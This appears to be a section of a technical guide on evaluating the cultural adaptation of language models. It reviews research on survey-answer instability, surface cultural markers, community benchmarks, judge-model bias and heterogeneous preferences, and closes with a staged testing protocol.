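Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers was 0.114, and these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. If reversing the options shifts an adapted model's answers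 by 0.12, a shift of 0.05 towards the target community's answers is not good evidence that the model fits that community better.

They found the same instability when models made decisions instead of answering questions about values. The models compared cover letters that differed in tone, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of one letter. Ratings changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when the models were asked to give reasons first. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also affected three dimensions.

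A forced choice can create a preference. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison among 11 countries when they offered one, but ranked the countries when they removed it. A test of an adapted model should therefore include a way to express no preference.

Khan and colleagues' results also suggest a minimum standard. A model adapted to Kenya should at least match Kenyan answers better than Tanzanian survey results do. They prompted models to answer as people from a given country would, and measured how far the answers were from that country's. With a hand-written cultural prompt, the average distance was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries, and with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, it was 1.94 times. Another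 country's survey results would usually have been a better guide than the prompted model. Comparing a model's single answers with national results may exaggerate the gap, and newer models may answer more consistently, but developers can still easily apply the standard.

Translating the test questions shows whether a model follows the target community's preferences in only one language. If people write a language in two scripts, the test should include both, because Ko found that the choice of Chinese script affected one model's answers more than removing its refusals did.

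An evaluation should report refusals separately. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and matches the target on 48 of those 60, it has matched the target on 80% of the questions it answered but only 48% of all the questions. A developer who reports only the first figure could improve it by making the model refuse the hardest questions.

All of these tests have to run on the version people will use, including its system prompt and any compression, because compression alone brought back refusals in R1 1776.

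### Do local names and details show cultural fit?

A re-aimed assistant might greet the Kenyan pupil in Swahili, mention a grandmother in Kisumu, and still give the secular reply. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured how much of the apparent cultural content in models' writing consists of such details. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, most of them stories and news items about people in 18 occupations. They extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as apple pie, the Latin Quarter and the abacus.

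A judge model rated each marker's relevance to each of the three cultural settings from 1 to 7. The setting linked to the text's own language scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher than the average of the other two, a possible sign that the models adapt well to each culture. The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the language in which each marker first appeared.

| Form of the marker | Correct guesses |
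|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

Much of the apparent difference between cultures came from wording and names. But names and places are part of a culture, so masking them removes some real cultural content. The study covers only the 6.6% of stories and news items that contained a marker, and the classifier saw each marker without the surrounding text.

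Developers can apply the same controls to an adapted model by translating its replies and the unchanged model's replies into one language, masking the names, and asking raters from the community to compare them. If the raters no longer prefer the adapted model's replies, the model has probably learned surface features, such as the community's language and names, without learning its values.

Local details can also be wrong in ways that counting them would miss. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities assessed stories with pictures made by AI. They considered whether names, foods, clothing and ways of speaking fitted both the story and the community. Some stories contained plausible details but failed because the model had forced them in or used the wrong register.

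Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models, in English and Igbo, on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. High multiple-choice scores depended heavily on pattern matching, and the same models did very poorly when free-form answers required culturally grounded reasoning.

Even people's own survey answers are a weak substitute for their judgments about real situations. The study of four Asian communities compared participants' answers to a general values questionnaire with the values they ranked highest in particular situations. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy may be low partly because the study used a language model to translate the situational values into the questionnaire's categories.

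### Benchmarks built from Reddit communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses Reddit members' votes on one another's comments to build 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities. In one task, a model reads a community's profile, a post and about four comments, and must pick the comment that the community liked best. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities, which matters because many target communities have little text online.

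In another task, a model sees a post, several comments and how the votes were split among them, and must identify the community that produced that pattern. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. Lin and Wei then removed the votes to check for leakage, meaning clues that let a model succeed without the skill under test. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, so it was right about 78% of the time without any information about what the community preferred. It could have identified the community from the topic and vocabulary, or from having seen similar threads in training. DeepSeek-V3 kept 94% of its accuracy, and GLM-4-32B, the model least affected by leakage, kept 70%.

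A developer can add a similar check to any test of a re-aimed model by removing the information that is supposed to matter. If the model still does almost as well, the test measures something else.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 pairs of contrasting forums, such as those for parents and for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from both forums in a pair, with the forums' names hidden, then wrote multiple-choice questions and predicted which answer each side would choose. The benchmark has 5,552 of these questions. The researchers steered 13 models towards each community, usually by putting 12 sample replies in the prompt. The best models matched GPT-4o's predictions about 65% of the time.

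The paper's 81% figure for humans appears to be a measure of agreement corrected for chance. On a question with two options, that would mean people matched about 91% of the labels, so the gap between people and models may be wider than it looks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also favour models that interpret communities as GPT-4o does.

The paired design still suits re-aiming because the test includes an answer for each community, so a developer can count how often the model gives the target community's answer, the source community's answer, or neither. The developer also needs to break the results down by subject. On questions about abortion, one Qwen model scored 81% and a small Llama model 28%, while all the models did relatively poorly on music and technology.

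Reddit communities differ from national or religious ones in that people choose to join them and most of the discussion is in English. Passing these tests shows that a method can adapt to a forum, but a developer would still have to test it with Kenyan raters.

### What judge models miss

The judge models in many of these tests may share the source community's values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward and judge models on artificial pairs of replies that differed in values, style or both. Without information about the user, the models preferred replies that gave little importance to God, authority and national pride. Most also preferred long, formal and difficult writing.

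The researchers then used about 200 statements about values and four about style to describe a user. The best model picked the reply that suited the user about 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% when it was given only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under those conditions. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the six models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points.

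A judge with these habits could mark a successful adaptation as a failure. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which the judge picks the re-aimed reply when raters from the target community prefer it, and $t$ the share in which it picks the unchanged reply when they prefer that. If the judge gives the re-aimed model a win rate of $q$, the raters' own win rate $p$ should be

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

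Suppose a secular-leaning judge has $s = 0.6$ and $t = 0.9$, and picks the re-aimed model in only 45% of comparisons. The formula gives a true win rate of 70%. The developer can estimate $s$ and $t$ from a few hundred pairs that people have also judged. These pairs should come from the disagreement set, since a judge's choices may match people's on ordinary questions but not on disputed ones. If $s + t$ is close to 1, the judge's choices carry almost no information and no correction will help.

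*JuICE* (2026) measured which cultural errors judge models overlook. Native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh checked 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice written by language models. In one, a character in Bangladesh visits a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, the scent of jasmine makes an Indonesian city pleasant, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Two judge models checked the same texts. An error entered the dataset only if all the people who reviewed it agreed.

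The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Marking exact passages is hard, and people would not agree perfectly on it either. Developers have also released stronger models since. But these ten models were worst at finding errors of connotation and missing context, which a foreign developer is also least likely to notice.

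Telling the judge to take the community's perspective may not solve the problem. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared judges of images and text with groups of raters from different cultures. Even when given a cultural persona or examples of a group's ratings, the judges still agreed with some groups more than others. The paper recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a judge's command of a language and its cultural competence can be independent. The judge in the Igbo study, for example, agreed closely with people about fluency but not about cultural depth.

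A judge can also rank replies correctly and still give misleading scores. If raters score three replies 6, 5 and 4 and the judge scores them 8, 7 and 6, the order is the same but each of the judge's scores is two points too high. Such a judge is adequate for choosing between two versions of a model, but not for deciding whether the result is good enough for the community. *Toward Cultural Alignment* therefore recommends checking both the order and the scores.

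Validating a judge model against people shows whether it reflects a community's preferences only if those people belong to the community. In CommunityBench, the majority vote of three judge models matched human verdicts in 97% of the cases where people had picked a winner. But those verdicts came from three paid annotators who had read a written profile of each community, not from its members. The result shows that the judge models interpret a profile much as human outsiders do.

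Ratings from the target community are the best evidence of fit, but raters may prefer a reply for reasons other than its values. The study of four Asian communities examined the reasons people in PRISM gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. If Kenyan raters prefer the re-aimed model, they may do so only because it writes clearer answers. Developers should ask raters for their reasons and compare replies of similar length and quality.

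### A community has no single preference

Values can differ nearly as much within a community as between communities. In the study of four Asian communities, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 between countries. A sample of young city-dwellers would therefore misrepresent the target community. Simulated raters would not fix this, because the language models the researchers asked to play community members varied too little and tended to resemble adults under 45.

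The instructions to raters also affect the result. People's own values differed from those they believed their community held. A Kenyan teacher might prefer the secular reply but expect most parents to want the religious one, so the developer has to decide which opinion to ask for.

Even with perfect data, a single reward may be unable to describe a mixed community. Suppose half of the parents at the Kenyan schools give rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to a devout, a mildly religious and a secular reply, and the other half don't care and choose at random. Then 69% of choices will favour the devout reply over the mild one, and 69% will favour the mild one over the secular one. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the odds for the two steps multiply, so 83% should favour the devout reply over the secular one. The actual figure is 74%, because half of the parents still choose at random. In *Direct Alignment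 with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry preferences cannot always be represented by a single Bradley-Terry model.

They also show that DPO does not maximise the community's average reward in such cases. With enough data, it ranks replies by how often they win against the other replies in the dataset. In their example, three equally large groups judge summaries.

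| Summary | Reward from group 1 | Reward from group 2 | Reward from group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first by a very small margin. Similarly, a community divided between devout and secular members could get a vague reply that few of them want.

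The ranking also depends on which replies the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. When answers were ranked by their number of wins, the top answer was only the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often the other answers appeared in comparisons changed the winner. A test set has the same weakness, so a developer who reports a win rate should also report how often the re-aimed model was compared with each kind of alternative.

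### Matching an average or a distribution

Suppose the pupil's question has a religious reply and a secular one, and 70% of the target raters prefer the religious reply while 30% prefer the secular one. Three models look better or worse depending on the measure.

| Model | Gives the majority's reply | Agrees with a randomly chosen rater | Gap from the community's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always religious | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
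| Religious 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0 points |
| Religious half of the time | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

If everyone gets the same answer, the first model pleases the most people, but the 30% who want the secular reply never get it. The second reproduces the community's division of opinion, but it gives secular replies to pupils at random, whether or not their families want them. It would work well for simulating a survey, but probably not as an assistant.

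Scores for matching a distribution can also mislead. Lin and Wei asked models to predict how a community's votes would be divided among several comments. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were the closest overall to the real votes, but it identified the most popular comment only 9.6% of the time, less often than guessing would. A model could get this result by spreading its predictions almost evenly, because the real votes were often fairly even too.

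da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, developed a measure that also takes into account who holds which view. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey from five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then had models answer as members of each group. Let $s_i$ and $m_i$ be the spread of answers from group $i$ in the survey and from the model, and $d$ a distance between 0 and 1. The measure has three parts:

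$$S_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_i\, d(s_i, m_i), \qquad S_{\text{adapt}} = \min\!\Big(A, \frac{1}{A}\Big), \qquad S_{\text{struct}} = \max(0, \rho)$$

Accuracy, $S_{\text{acc}}$, measures how close the model comes to each group on average. Adaptability, $S_{\text{adapt}}$, depends on $A$, the typical distance between two groups in the model's answers divided by the typical distance in the survey. It falls if the model flattens or exaggerates the differences between groups. Structure uses the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of distances, which is high if the same groups are far apart in both. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three parts, so one very low part pulls it down. For example, scores of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.06 give 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

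The researchers tested 164 combinations of model, question and way of obtaining answers, with questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. Median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure score was only 0.06. Giving every group the same average answer matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations. Most of the accuracy therefore came from being near the average, and the models had learned very little about which groups differ. Dividing respondents into so many groups makes each group's answers noisier, which would lower even a good model's structure score.

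They also fine-tuned six models on German or Mexican survey data. The Mexican training brought the models 0.038 closer to Mexico's average but lowered the overall score within Mexico by 0.010. It also reduced the differences between Mexican groups, with median adaptability falling from 0.62 to 0.42. The German training did not improve the match to the average, and when the models wrote full answers, it moved them 0.087 further from Germany's. A developer who checked only the distance to the Mexican average would have reported a success, although the models had become no better at distinguishing groups within Mexico, such as elderly widows and young graduates.

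The models gave these survey answers while playing a role, and the prompts and training data were in English. An assistant doesn't have to imitate every group in Mexico, but separate scores for each group would show whether an improvement for the majority made the fit worse for a minority.

### A test protocol in order of cost

Khan and colleagues recommend registering tests in advance so that researchers cannot select the results they like. Developers can choose the questions, the placebo community and the smallest worthwhile improvement before they run any tests. They can then start with tests that need no new human data and pay raters only for a model that passes them.

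1. Run the unchanged model and the exact version that people will use on published survey questions. Ask each question with the options in different orders, in several wordings, and in every language and script the community uses. Count the refusals. This costs only computing time, plus some translation, and is cheap enough to repeat after every update.
2. Compare the answers with published results for the target, source and placebo communities, and for large groups within the target. Stop if the model has moved no closer to the target than to the placebo, or if rewording the questions moves it further than re-aiming did.
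3. Have both models write full answers to ordinary requests, including some that don't mention values. Ask judge models from at least two families to compare the answers, swapping their order and masking local names. Treat the results as a way to find problems, not as a final score.
4. Pay a panel from the target community to compare a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Ask for reasons and for anything that sounds wrong. Four hundred independent judgments give a margin of error of about 5 points on a win rate, and they also show how far to trust the judges.
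5. Recruit larger panels in both communities, with a range of ages, regions and religions, and have several people rate every pair. Use some of the raters to build the disagreement set and the rest to score the model. Report the results for shared and disputed pairs separately, and for each large group within the target community.
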